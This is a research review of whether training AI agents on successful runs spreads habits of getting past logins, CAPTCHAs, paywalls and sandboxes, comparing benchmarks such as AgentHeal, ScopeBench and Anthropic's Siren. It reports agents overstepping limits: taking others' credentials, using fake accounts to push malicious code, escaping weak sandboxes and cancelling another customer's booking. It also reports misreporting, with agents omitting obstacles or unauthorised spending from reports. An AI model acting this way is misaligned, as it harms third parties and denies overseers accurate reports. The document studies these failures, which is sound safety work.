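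On new tasks where a destructive action was possible but unnecessary, this student chose one first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. In a simulation that carried out the actions, 33.9% of the student's runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% of the untrained model's. Part of the increase in the simulation may come from the style of the plans, because even a student whose teacher was trained to prefer reversible actions reached 11.2%.

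Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the habit over. A second model checked 1,200 kept plans for any hint of deletion and found one, and removing it did not weaken the effect. The filter discarded plans for some tasks far more often than for others, so the mix of remaining tasks might reveal the teacher's habit even if no single plan did.

This is a severe test, because Dang and colleagues deliberately built the habit into the teacher. The size of the effect also varied widely across the three repetitions of the first test, which gave 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%. When the prompt explicitly forbade destruction, the students nearly always obeyed. An agent with a similar habit of getting past barriers might therefore still stop at a page that clearly refuses access, and cause more trouble where the rule is less explicit.

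Their result is also relevant to self-training that restarts from the original model each round, as STaR does. Restarting should remove a bad habit the model picked up in an earlier round. But if the next training set consists of runs by the model that had the habit, training on them might bring it back, even if the developers deleted every run that shows it.

### A password the agent never tried

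Suppose an agent needs a company's revenue figure and meets a login. In its reasoning, it considers guessing the password. Before trying, it runs one more search and happens to find the figure in a public press release. The success judge passes the run, and so does a compliance filter, because the agent did nothing forbidden. Fine-tuning then trains the model on the whole run, including the idea of guessing, which it might act on in a later task where there is no press release.

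Whether such runs make guessing more common could depend on the prompt, as it did for Azarbal and colleagues. Suppose the agent normally considers a guess in 20% of its runs at a login and tries it in half of those, or 10% overall. To collect more successes, the developers add an instruction to finish the task at any cost. In 100 runs, the agent now considers guessing in 60 and tries it in 30. The developers delete those 30. Of the 70 that are left, 30 still contain the idea, which is 43%. (All these figures are invented, and they assume that runs with and without the idea succeed equally often.)

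If the developers keep the instruction in the prompt during training, the share of runs in which the model considers guessing falls from 60% to 43%, and the training data contains no examples of it guessing, so training should reduce guessing. If they remove the instruction, the share rises from its usual 20% to 43%. If the model still guesses in half of the runs where it considers doing so, it will guess in about 21% of all its runs, twice as often as before.

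Training on the kept runs also teaches the model not to act on the idea, because the agent never acts on it in those runs. In this example, guessing becomes less common only if the share of ideas the agent acts on falls from half to below about 23%. Which lesson is stronger may depend on the model's tendencies before training. Readers of Azarbal and colleagues' post suggested that GPT-4.1 hacked less after training because it already thought about hacking, so it mainly learned not to go through with it.

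Developers do change prompts between collecting runs and training on them. Pahuja and colleagues told the agents that collected Explorer's data to stop at logins, then trained smaller models under a different prompt. That change might help, because the smaller models could learn the caution in the runs as their normal behaviour. Dang and colleagues saw a cautious habit pass from teacher to student. The student of the teacher that preferred reversible actions chose them in 83% of trials even when the task called for deletion. In their web tests, Hahm and colleagues told agents to try not to reject the user's demands. If developers used an instruction like that to collect runs and then dropped it for training, the trained models could learn to be less cautious even without it.

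### How a login differs from a test suite

A model that cheats on the task-setter's test suite usually gives the user a program that doesn't work, so researchers can find hacks by checking whether programs that pass the tests actually work. An agent that gets past a login may still return the right figure, so developers who want to delete circumventions have to examine its actions and find out who had given permission. Perfect labels are therefore much harder to get on the web than in these experiments.

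Developers also have less freedom to grant permission in the training prompt because a login belongs to someone else. They can truthfully tell a model that it may cheat on their own tests or sign in on practice sites they built, but they cannot give that permission for another company's site. A false claim of permission might even teach an agent that a line in a prompt is enough to override a site's refusal. It is also uncertain whether granting permission during training makes the workaround itself less common later. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with encouragement to hack hardly hacked once the encouragement was removed, but in *Steering RL Training* the protection was modest and varied between runs.

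Cheating on a badly protected test suite can work every time, but a website may block most attempts to get past its barriers. If it does, the habit can die out, according to the selection formula. An agent that has learned to get past one kind of CAPTCHA may also have no technique that works on a login or a paywall, so it could become more willing to try without succeeding more often.

The focus on code limits the comparison further. Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked much more often on software tasks than on others, so a habit learned on test suites might hardly affect how an agent browses the web. But an agent trained on successful runs past real barriers would have practised in situations much more like those it would later face, and in these experiments hacks spread most readily to tasks that resembled the training.

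## AgentHeal: how current agents behave at paywalls, CAPTCHAs and rate limits

AgentHeal, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, gives more direct evidence of what agents do at a login or a paywall than experiments on cheating at code. It tested 13 models at access barriers and recorded whether each one stopped, asked for help, found another source or broke a rule. The results indicate how common forbidden actions are among current agents, but not what kind of training produced them.

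### The tasks and the unstated policy

AgentHeal has 855 tasks. In each one, a user asks for something specific and supplies a link, but in most of them the agent cannot open the linked page. Liu and colleagues sort the barriers into nine families. Five cover deliberate restrictions on access: CAPTCHAs and other human checks, logins, paywalls, rules against bots, and legal restrictions such as regional blocks. Three cover pages that have moved or disappeared, sites that have changed version, and pages whose data is out of date. The last covers both rate limits and server outages.

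Most of the tasks take place in a sandbox of 161 invented websites. It contains 225 requests, and each appears in three versions:

1. The link works, so there is no barrier.
2. The link is blocked, but the agent can reach a legitimate copy or another version of the same work.
3. The link is blocked, and the agent can find only misleading look-alikes or nothing at all.

The user's words are identical in all three. The sandbox's general search engine mostly returns look-alikes, so an agent has to find the legitimate sources through web archives or specialised indexes, which takes 4.2 steps on average.

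The other 180 tasks use real barriers from 121 websites. Liu and colleagues captured the pages in October 2026 and replay them offline, together with each site's robots.txt rules. The agents can search, open pages, run commands, wait and ask the user a question. They have 60 steps and finish with a report that gives the answer, its source and whatever blocked them.

The benchmark's policy forbids agents from solving human checks for the user, extracting text hidden behind a paywall, opening pages that robots.txt disallows, disguising their identity or using leaked credentials. They may sign in with credentials the user supplied. The agents don't see this policy in the main test. Liu and colleagues reason that websites signal their restrictions and that agents should respect them without being told. This is a fair expectation for CAPTCHAs, which are visible on the page. But an agent learns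 of a robots.txt rule only if it opens the file, so some of the recorded violations may be oversights.

### A score that multiplies success by compliance

An agent gets credit for a run only if it serves the user's exact goal and takes no forbidden action along the way:

success = I(no forbidden action) × I(goal preserved)

Each I equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first is itself a product over all steps of the run, ∏ I(aₜ ∉ Π), where aₜ is the action at step t and Π is the set of forbidden actions. One forbidden action makes the whole product zero, even if the agent then finds the right answer by permitted means.

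Which responses preserve the goal depends on what the agent could have reached within the rules. In the table, C is the set of reachable copies of the requested version, V is the set of other reachable versions, and S is the set of sources the agent used for its answer.

| Reachable within the rules | What the agent must do | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Take the answer from a copy | S ∩ C ≠ ∅ |
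| Only another version, such as a preprint | Answer from it and declare that it differs | ∅ ≠ S ⊆ V and c = other |
| Neither | Give no answer and name the barrier correctly | y = ∅ and d = β |

Here c is the agent's declaration about the version, y is its answer, d is its diagnosis and β is the actual barrier. In the last case, the agent also earns credit for asking the user for help when only the user can unlock the page.

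An agent can therefore succeed by stopping correctly or by handing over to the user, which ordinary success judges rarely allow. But if an open archive holds a copy of a paywalled article, an agent that asks the user to sign in gets no credit, even though a user with a subscription might have been happy to sign in.

Liu and colleagues gave the look-alikes and other versions in the sandbox different figures from the requested page so that they could trace each answer to its source. An exact copy has the same figure as the blocked page, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the agent used the copy or got past the paywall. A program therefore first searches the log of the agent's requests for forbidden actions. A language model then judges the final report, and its judgments matched those of human experts on more than 95% of a sample.

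### Capable agents and cautious agents

In the sandbox, the average success rate was 89.4% without barriers and 43.7% with them. On the real-web tasks it was 63.4%. The table shows six of the 13 models. "Recovered" is the share of recoverable tasks in which the agent got the information from a legitimate source without a violation. "Truthful stops" is the share of unrecoverable tasks that the agent handled correctly. Both come from the sandbox.

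| Model | Success, no barrier | Success, barrier | Recovered | Truthful stops | Violations, sandbox | Violations, real web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9% | 56.9% | 27.6% | 88.0% | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 95.6% | 55.8% | 48.7% | 78.2% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.9% | 57.8% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 99.1% | 27.1% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 28.7% | 42.1% |
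| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 34.9% | 11.1% | 61.8% | 7.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 46.0% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 13.6% | 25.6% |
| Average of all 13 | 89.4% | 43.7% | 35.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% | 17.7% |

MiniMax-3.1-Flash had the best score without barriers but the second worst with them. It broke a rule in more than a quarter of its sandbox runs and stopped truthfully in fewer than a fifth of the unrecoverable tasks. A developer who tested it only on working pages would not see either problem.

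Claude Haiku 5.5 scored well mainly because it nearly always recognised when a task was unrecoverable, though it recovered few of the others. Half of the blocked sandbox tasks are unrecoverable, so an agent that gave up every time and named the barrier correctly would score 50%. Eight of the 13 models scored less than that. The fall from 89.4% to 43.7% therefore reflects agents failing to stop as well as failing to find other sources.

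Most models also took more steps on unrecoverable tasks than on recoverable ones. On the unrecoverable tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged more than 37 steps, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol averaged fewer than ten. Longer runs give an agent more chances to break a rule. If each step had a hypothetical 0.5% chance of breaking one, a 10-step run would have about a 5% chance of at least one violation, and a 40-step run about 18%.

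The higher violation rate on the real web doesn't clearly support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that authentic barriers lead models to make far more unauthorised attempts. The published sandbox percentages are consistent with a calculation over all 675 runs, a third of which had no barrier. If violations were rare in the runs without barriers, the average rate at sandbox barriers would be about 16.5%, close to the 17.7% on real pages. On the same assumption, MiniMax-3.1-Flash would have nearly equal rates in both settings, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would still break rules almost twice as often on real pages, so the difference may be genuine for some models.

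The violation rates also combine all nine families and include failed attempts, so a rate of 17.7% is not the share of CAPTCHAs that agents defeat.

### Stating the rules

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added the access policy and a checklist for the final report to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's prompt. The model's success rate at sandbox barriers rose from 57.8% to 70.7%, truthful stops rose from 68.4% to 82.7%, and violations fell from 11.0% to 8.3%.

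Three quarters of the violations therefore remained after the agent received explicit rules. Because the agent received the policy and the checklist together, it is unclear how much each contributed. The checklist probably explains part of the rise in truthful stops, since it included instructions for reporting a task the agent could not complete legitimately. Running the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, made little difference to the violation rate, which was 11.4%.

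### Why the scores don't identify a training method

The 13 models differ in size, age, developer, training data and safety training, and AgentHeal does not compare any of them before and after a particular kind of training. A high violation rate in one model could come from self-training on successes, distillation, reinforcement learning or weak safety training. Claude Haiku 5.5 could have learned its caution from examples of refusals or from something else.

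The Qwen models come closest to a controlled comparison. Qwen3.8-27B recovered four times as much as Qwen3-8B in the sandbox, but it also broke rules nearly twice as often and stopped truthfully less often. The two models differ in generation as well as size, though Liu and colleagues treat the result as an effect of size. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model barely larger than Qwen3-8B, recovered 32.4%, with violations at 11.3% and truthful stops at 45.3%. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 11.1%, 7.3% and 61.8%. Something other than size must account for much of the change, and newer training is an obvious candidate.

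We would expect this pattern if training for success made agents more willing to get past barriers, but also if the newer models were just more persistent and so had more chances to break a rule. GPT-6.1-Sol recovered slightly more than Qwen3.8-27B with about half the violations, so skill at finding content doesn't require a high violation rate.

A direct test would train copies of one model on differently filtered runs and measure each copy on AgentHeal. The selection formula also requires the pass rate of runs that circumvent a barrier, which the published results don't include. The scoring program labels a run as a violation as soon as it finds a forbidden request and assigns no other outcome, so the results don't show how many of those runs an ordinary judge would have passed.

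### Other benchmarks retry, remove or fail blocked tasks

WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on live websites, was meant to avoid CAPTCHAs, but sites such as Amazon now sometimes show them. Most of the evaluations that Akkil and colleagues examined include no explanation of how such blocks were handled, so two agents with the same score may have been tested under different rules.

Emergence WebVoyager, Akkil and colleagues' revision of the WebVoyager benchmark, allows human help at CAPTCHAs. Akkil and colleagues consider it "both unrealistic and ethically problematic" to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own. Evaluators can also repeat a run that failed for an outside reason, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or an outage, but not one that failed because the agent made a mistake. Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI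 had reported on WebVoyager. The tasks also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the CAPTCHA rule.

A repeat replaces the run in which the agent met the block, and with it the evidence of how the agent responded.

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) removed blocked websites altogether. It dropped the Cambridge Dictionary, with 43 tasks, from WebVoyager and nine websites, with 20 tasks in total, from Online-Mind2Web, a similar benchmark. An Online-Mind2Web site was dropped if at least half of the runs on it ended with the agent reporting a block. At the Cambridge Dictionary, agents reported the site's bot check in 93% of 86 runs. The agents may well have been right to stop in many of those runs, but removing the site also removed those runs from the results.

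The removal rule depends on the website, not on which agent did well, so it doesn't favour any of the agents under comparison. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 3,128 successful runs from practice websites, then compared the original and trained versions on the live web, which AgentHeal doesn't do. This test could have measured whether training on ordinary successes changes what an agent does at a CAPTCHA. Unfortunately, the rule left Online-Mind2Web sites where only 5 of 560 earlier runs included a reported block, far too few for a comparison.

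Pham-Dinh and colleagues spaced out visits to each Online-Mind2Web site and state that their agents never solve CAPTCHAs or otherwise bypass bot checks. But they set up the browser to look like an ordinary desktop browser and not reveal that a program was operating it. AgentHeal's policy might count that as a disguise, although the developers, not the agent, chose the setting.

### A benchmark that expects an attempt

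The rules of *ClawBench*, a set of 153 everyday tasks on live websites, instead push agents to try to get past barriers. The prompt tells the agent that it acts with the user's full authorisation and must not ask for confirmation or more information. The judge's instructions say that an agent blocked by a CAPTCHA should try to solve it, and that it fails if it cannot. But if a site demands a phone number that the agent doesn't have, the judge passes the agent as long as it completed every earlier step.

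The model GLM-5 had that prompt in the Zillow run mentioned earlier, in which it failed to file a rental application. It tried to pass the human check as soon as it arrived. Partway through the run, it correctly identified the page as bot protection and wrote that it could not easily get past it. It then kept trying, without success, before switching to another site.

*ClawBench* presents this run as a failure to recover from an obstacle that the agent had recognised. If the run is judged by what the agent had permission to do, the agent had identified where it should have stopped or called the user. The prompt ruled out most questions to the user, and the scoring rule, which the agent could not see, gave no credit for stopping. In another run, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used part of its budget writing a program to solve a CAPTCHA. The researchers inspected 26 failed runs by that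 model and found bot protection in 8, more than any other cause.

The paper's ethics statement says nobody should use the benchmark to bypass access controls or anti-bot systems. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's judge, which requires agents to attempt every CAPTCHA.

### Stated limits under pressure

AgentHeal's agents mostly have to infer the rules from the websites. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gives agents explicit limits in advance, then sets tasks they can't complete without breaking those limits. Its 30 tasks are simulated security tests in which a client asks the agent to check a reported weakness and retrieve a secret code. In one, the agent can read the code only by changing who a support ticket belongs to, which it has been told not to do. Submitting the code therefore proves that the agent broke the limits, and the best possible result is to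 stop without it.

Eight models made 1,440 runs under such limits. In 227 runs, the submitted code proved that the agent had crossed the limit. A language-model judge then read the complete records of the other runs and found 331 more violations, including 46 in which the agent had obtained the code but not submitted it. Individual models crossed the limit in 13% to 66% of their runs.

The judge was somewhat too strict. In an audit of 100 runs, a human expert found no violation the judge had missed, but rejected 14 of the 50 it had flagged. If the same error rate holds throughout, about a third of all attempts contained a violation, rather than the 39% in the raw counts.

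These rates are higher than AgentHeal's, but the two benchmarks are not comparable. Every ScopeBench task forces a choice between the goal and the limit, and Caldwell and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound on the rates they would see if a permitted route existed. The tasks also resemble hacking contests, which might make a model more or less careful. Rewriting the limits as a formal document made no consistent difference.

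More capable models were not consistently more or less restrained. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when there were no limits, and it respected the limits in 70% of runs, compared with 34% for Sonnet. Trinity Large Thinking had the best record on limits but completed only 12% of tasks even without them, so it may often have been unable to reach the forbidden step. Inability can also look like restraint at CAPTCHAs. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, the agent Browser Use sometimes found the right part of a CAPTCHA to click and then failed to click it. A study that counted only CAPTCHAs passed would not distinguish these failures from refusals.

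### The scoring rules as training filters

A developer could turn any of these scoring rules into a filter by training only on the runs that pass. The effect on the four responses to a barrier would vary widely:

| Scoring rule | Correct stop | Hand-over | Permitted alternative | Circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHeal | Kept if no acceptable source was reachable | Kept if only the user could unlock the page | Kept, with any difference in version declared | Discarded if detected |
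| ClawBench | Discarded at a CAPTCHA | Ruled out by the prompt | Discarded if on another site | Kept |
| Emergence WebVoyager | Discarded | Kept at a CAPTCHA if the task is then completed | Discarded if on another site | No stated rule against it |
| Back to Basics | No examples from removed sites | No examples from removed sites | No examples from removed sites | No examples from removed sites |
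| ScopeBench, submitted code only | Discarded | Discarded | None exists | Kept |
| ScopeBench, code and judge | Kept | Kept | None exists | Discarded |

The ScopeBench code check would be the worst filter, because every run it selected for training would contain a violation. It would keep the 227 runs in which an agent broke the limit and submitted the code, and discard all 882 in which neither the check nor the judge found a violation. Training on the 882 clean runs instead would avoid this, but they include runs in which a weak agent merely made no progress. ScopeBench doesn't require the agent to report truthfully why it stopped, so the model could learn to give up without explanation.

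Removing blocked websites, like deleting blocked runs from training data, avoids rewarding circumvention, but the model then learns nothing from those sites.

AgentHeal's rule would reward behaviour that both a site owner and a user would want. Of the earlier 100 runs at a paywall, its filter would keep only the 20 that used an open copy. In the matching task with no open copy, it would keep runs where the agent stopped and reported truthfully, or asked the user for help if only the user could unlock the page. Training on both versions could teach an agent to look for another source first and to stop if there is none.

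The rule is hard to apply outside a benchmark. Liu and colleagues know which sources an agent could have reached, because they built the sandbox and checked the alternatives for the real pages. On the open web, a developer usually cannot be sure that no copy exists, so they cannot tell a correct stop from a premature one. The check for forbidden actions also relies on known patterns in the log, so it could miss a new way past a barrier, and the agent would earn credit for using it.

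A developer who used AgentHeal's rule to filter training runs might also have to discard many of the correct stops, to keep the agent from giving up on tasks it could finish. If the average model in AgentHeal attempted all 675 sandbox tasks, the filter would keep about 201 runs without a barrier, 66 that found another source and 131 that stopped truthfully or asked for help. That last group would make up a third of the training set, far more than the 3% of refusals in SCOPE, where a larger share lowered task success.

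## Anthropic and OpenAI models: reported behaviour and stated rules at obstacles

Anthropic and OpenAI test how their models behave at obstacles and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The tests concentrate on one form of circumvention, in which an agent uses files or credentials that nobody gave it. Each model goes through many stages of training, and the developers rarely say which stage produced a behaviour, so their reports are much better evidence of what the models do than of why they do it.

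### Borrowed credentials

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic describes the model as well aligned but notes an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes some of the details. In rare cases the model sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and in internal trials it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which work like passwords for programs. In one case, according to American Bazaar, it used someone else's token for the code-hosting site GitHub. A judge that checks only whether the agent completed its task would not detect this.

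Telling Opus 4.6 not to do such things helped only partly. *Section 4a*, a public summary of the system card for the later model Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models "hacked" tasks on a graphical desktop, which presumably means finishing them by a route the test did not intend. With prompts that discouraged hacking, Opus 4.6 hacked in 31.6% of cases, compared with 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.8% for Mythos Preview.

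Despite the low score, Mythos Preview reportedly sometimes searched for credentials it had not been given, including ones for messaging and source control, and tried to widen its own permissions. The report comes from an anonymous wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, which is a weak source and gives no rates. If it is right, a model can improve a great deal on one test of workarounds and still use other workarounds.

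In the most serious case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

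With only 43 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The runs also came from a hacking challenge, where the agent is told to get past defences and the only question is whose defences it may attack. A shopping agent at a login page has not been given that task.

In a September 2026 system card that covers Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports overreaching actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions in ordinary use. This figure doesn't show how often the model oversteps when it meets an obstacle, because most completions probably involve none. If one completion in 1,000 involved an obstacle and the model overstepped in 5% of those, the overall rate would be 0.005%, which is still within what Anthropic reports. Developers therefore need to test models on tasks that contain obstacles to learn how they handle them.

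### Weak sandboxes with something useful outside

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's Siren test. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The researchers deliberately weakened the sandbox and placed something outside it that would help the agent finish its task.

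*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, says that Anthropic's Siren test has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The tasks are routine system maintenance, and the bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The instructions may add urgency or tell the agent to search, but they never ask it to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use anything outside. A second, hardened sandbox around the first prevents real damage. The models run without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

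Siren has three categories: reaching or trying to reach outside, using outside files or credentials, and using them without reasonable authorisation. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the November 2026 release that seem to match the second category.

| Model | Used outside files or credentials | Used them without reasonable authorisation |
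|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

(The range in the last column covers the whole Claude 5.5 family and Mythos 5.2 together.)

This is a large improvement within a few months, but the newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. About 2% to 8% of those cases ended in unauthorised use, so the models usually left alone what they found. This difference matters to a site owner, because probing for access is less serious than using it. However, a developer who deletes only completed violations from the training data would keep the runs in which the agent probed but went no further.

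Siren's flaws are also openings that nobody closed, whereas a CAPTCHA or a paywall actively blocks the agent. A model that has learned to respect barriers may still use such openings.

Anthropic also tested a prompt that described the sandbox, stated the limits on access and told the agent to stop and report when it lacked a permission. The prompt cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, and for the newest models the rate fell to about 2% or lower. AgentHeal, by Liu and colleagues, reports a much weaker effect from a written policy, which removed only a quarter of DeepSeek's violations, but the models and obstacles differ too much for a direct comparison.

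Two further measures were a tool that let the agent report a flaw in the sandbox, and "auto mode", which checks each action before it runs. With all the measures combined, unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. The reporting tool gives an agent an action to take when it should not go on, which the small models trained on Explorer's data lacked.

### Better training or better test-taking

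Anthropic has not established why the newer models do better. According to 杨, the company thinks that supervised training data and reinforcement learning environments that teach the model to respect boundaries may have contributed, along with factors it has yet to identify. This is the clearest statement by either developer connecting such conduct to training, but it covers only the improvement and doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so ready to use other people's credentials.

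The other possible explanation for newer models' better behaviour is that they more often realise they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagree on whether its successors behave better because of improved training or because they notice the evaluation.

In Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, an investigator examines the model's internal states for each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The essay criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the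 awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

Test awareness alone seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were almost equally aware of being tested in the audits, yet their rates of unauthorised use in Siren were at most 1.6% and 12.7%. The audits and Siren are different tests, though, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

Rewards for completing tasks may explain why the released models borrow credentials, but this is a reasonable inference that none of the reports discussed here tests. Anthropic comes close to suggesting it in the Mythos 5.1 card, which describes the overreaching actions as aimed at completing the user's task and not at any independent goal. However, a model could learn this focus on the task from reinforcement learning on task success, from fine-tuning on successful runs, or from human text full of people who get things done. *When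 the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the Opus 4.6 system card, objects that Anthropic catalogues the token-grabbing and the unauthorised emails without investigating what in training produces them. Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment showed that rewarding cheats on code can lead to wider misconduct, but under conditions that the researchers arranged for the purpose.

### OpenAI: fewer oversteps, less mention of obstacles

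OpenAI tested for a similar tendency using difficult or impossible tasks, in an evaluation based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of real deployment, overstepped its limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

An impossible task is the right kind of test here because a model can pass only by stopping correctly or handing the task over. A score of zero is stronger evidence when it covers more attempts. Zero violations in 100 attempts would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a model may avoid a known failure more reliably than it handles obstacles its developers haven't thought of.

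In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

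OpenAI's result indicates that a model can get better at leaving barriers alone while getting worse at reporting them. A violation rate would measure only the improvement. The user might still receive a report based on three files without being told that it should have covered four.

Training an agent on runs judged successful could produce this pattern, because judges that rely on the agent's own account are more likely to pass a run whose report doesn't mention a missing file than one whose report admits it. Whether this happened to GPT-6.2 is unknown, and other explanations, such as training for shorter reports, would fit equally well.

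*OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report.

### What the written rules ask for

Both companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's document, Claude's constitution, covers obstacles such as failed tests, denied permissions and confirmation steps that cause delay. In such cases Claude should take care not to rationalise cheating, and be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply or that the situation isn't real. It may report that it sees no way to do the task as specified, which the constitution describes as much better than subverting a safeguard.

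That comes close to endorsing an agent's decision to stop when stopping is correct, though an ordinary success filter discards such runs. Under the constitution, Claude should also behave consistently "whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed", a line that cheema quotes.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under faithfulness, the foundational value, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI justifies the change by arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

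Users' instructions rarely cover what an agent should do at a barrier. Someone who asks for a figure from an article has usually given no thought to the paywall. Following that request faithfully could mean getting the figure by any means, or only in a way the user would be happy to defend. An agent that omits a missing file from its report clearly falls short of honesty, but how it handles the paywall also depends on how it weighs the user's goal against the interests of the publisher, who isn't in the conversation.

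A model trained to follow written rules like these can still break them. Mythos 5 appeared months after the constitution and still used outside files or credentials in 39% of the weak-sandbox scenarios. If its other training rewarded finishing tasks, the two kinds of training may have conflicted, but Anthropic has not published the comparison that would show whether they did.

### Logins, CAPTCHAs and paywalls in products

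When OpenAI introduced Operator, its first browsing agent, in January 2025, it said it had trained the agent to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. A released agent's behaviour at a CAPTCHA is therefore weak evidence about the effects of self-training, because the developer may have taught that response separately. Claude in Chrome refused all 20 of the CAPTCHAs mentioned earlier, but that response may also have been taught separately.

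Newer models apply a more general rule. GPT-6 Astra asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and in Codex it carries on with work that doesn't depend on the reply. OpenAI says that if the user doesn't respond, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for input on consequential decisions. Signing in to somebody's account should count as consequential. Reading past a paywall is a less obvious case, because nothing changes on the site and nobody is charged.

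In *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (*Columbia Journalism Review*), Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska (2025) asked two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, for the full text of a long subscriber-only article in *MIT Technology Review*. Both produced it. The same companies' standard chatbots replied that they could not open the article because the publisher had blocked them.

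The difference here probably comes from the product. An AI browser looks to a website like a person using an ordinary browser, so blocks aimed at the companies' crawlers don't stop it. Some paywalls also hide text from human readers but leave it available to software. The browser may therefore not have detected any refusal. A study that compared only Atlas and the ChatGPT website might wrongly attribute their different handling of paywalls to a difference between models.

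### A place in a gym class

In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported an incident involving a barrier that a user wanted removed. The user, Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products and was trying out OpenClaw, an agent platform. Willison (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card had warned of overly agentic behaviour.

TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that a user, Andrew, asked an AI agent to book him a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved places well beyond the normal booking window. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class that week, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the system let one customer cancel another's place, and tested this by cancelling the place of the person who was first on the list. Andrew asked the agent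 to undo the cancellation, and it replied that it couldn't.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, give the same outline. ASD stresses that the agent did what the user had requested in a way he had not explicitly approved. The details of the exchange come from Andrew. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment when Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* appeared.

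Andrew did ask to jump the queue, so he is partly responsible. But the agent would have done better to tell him that the list had an order and it had no permitted way to change it, or to suggest that he phone the gym. It did report truthfully what it had done, unlike the OpenAI agent that spent the test money.

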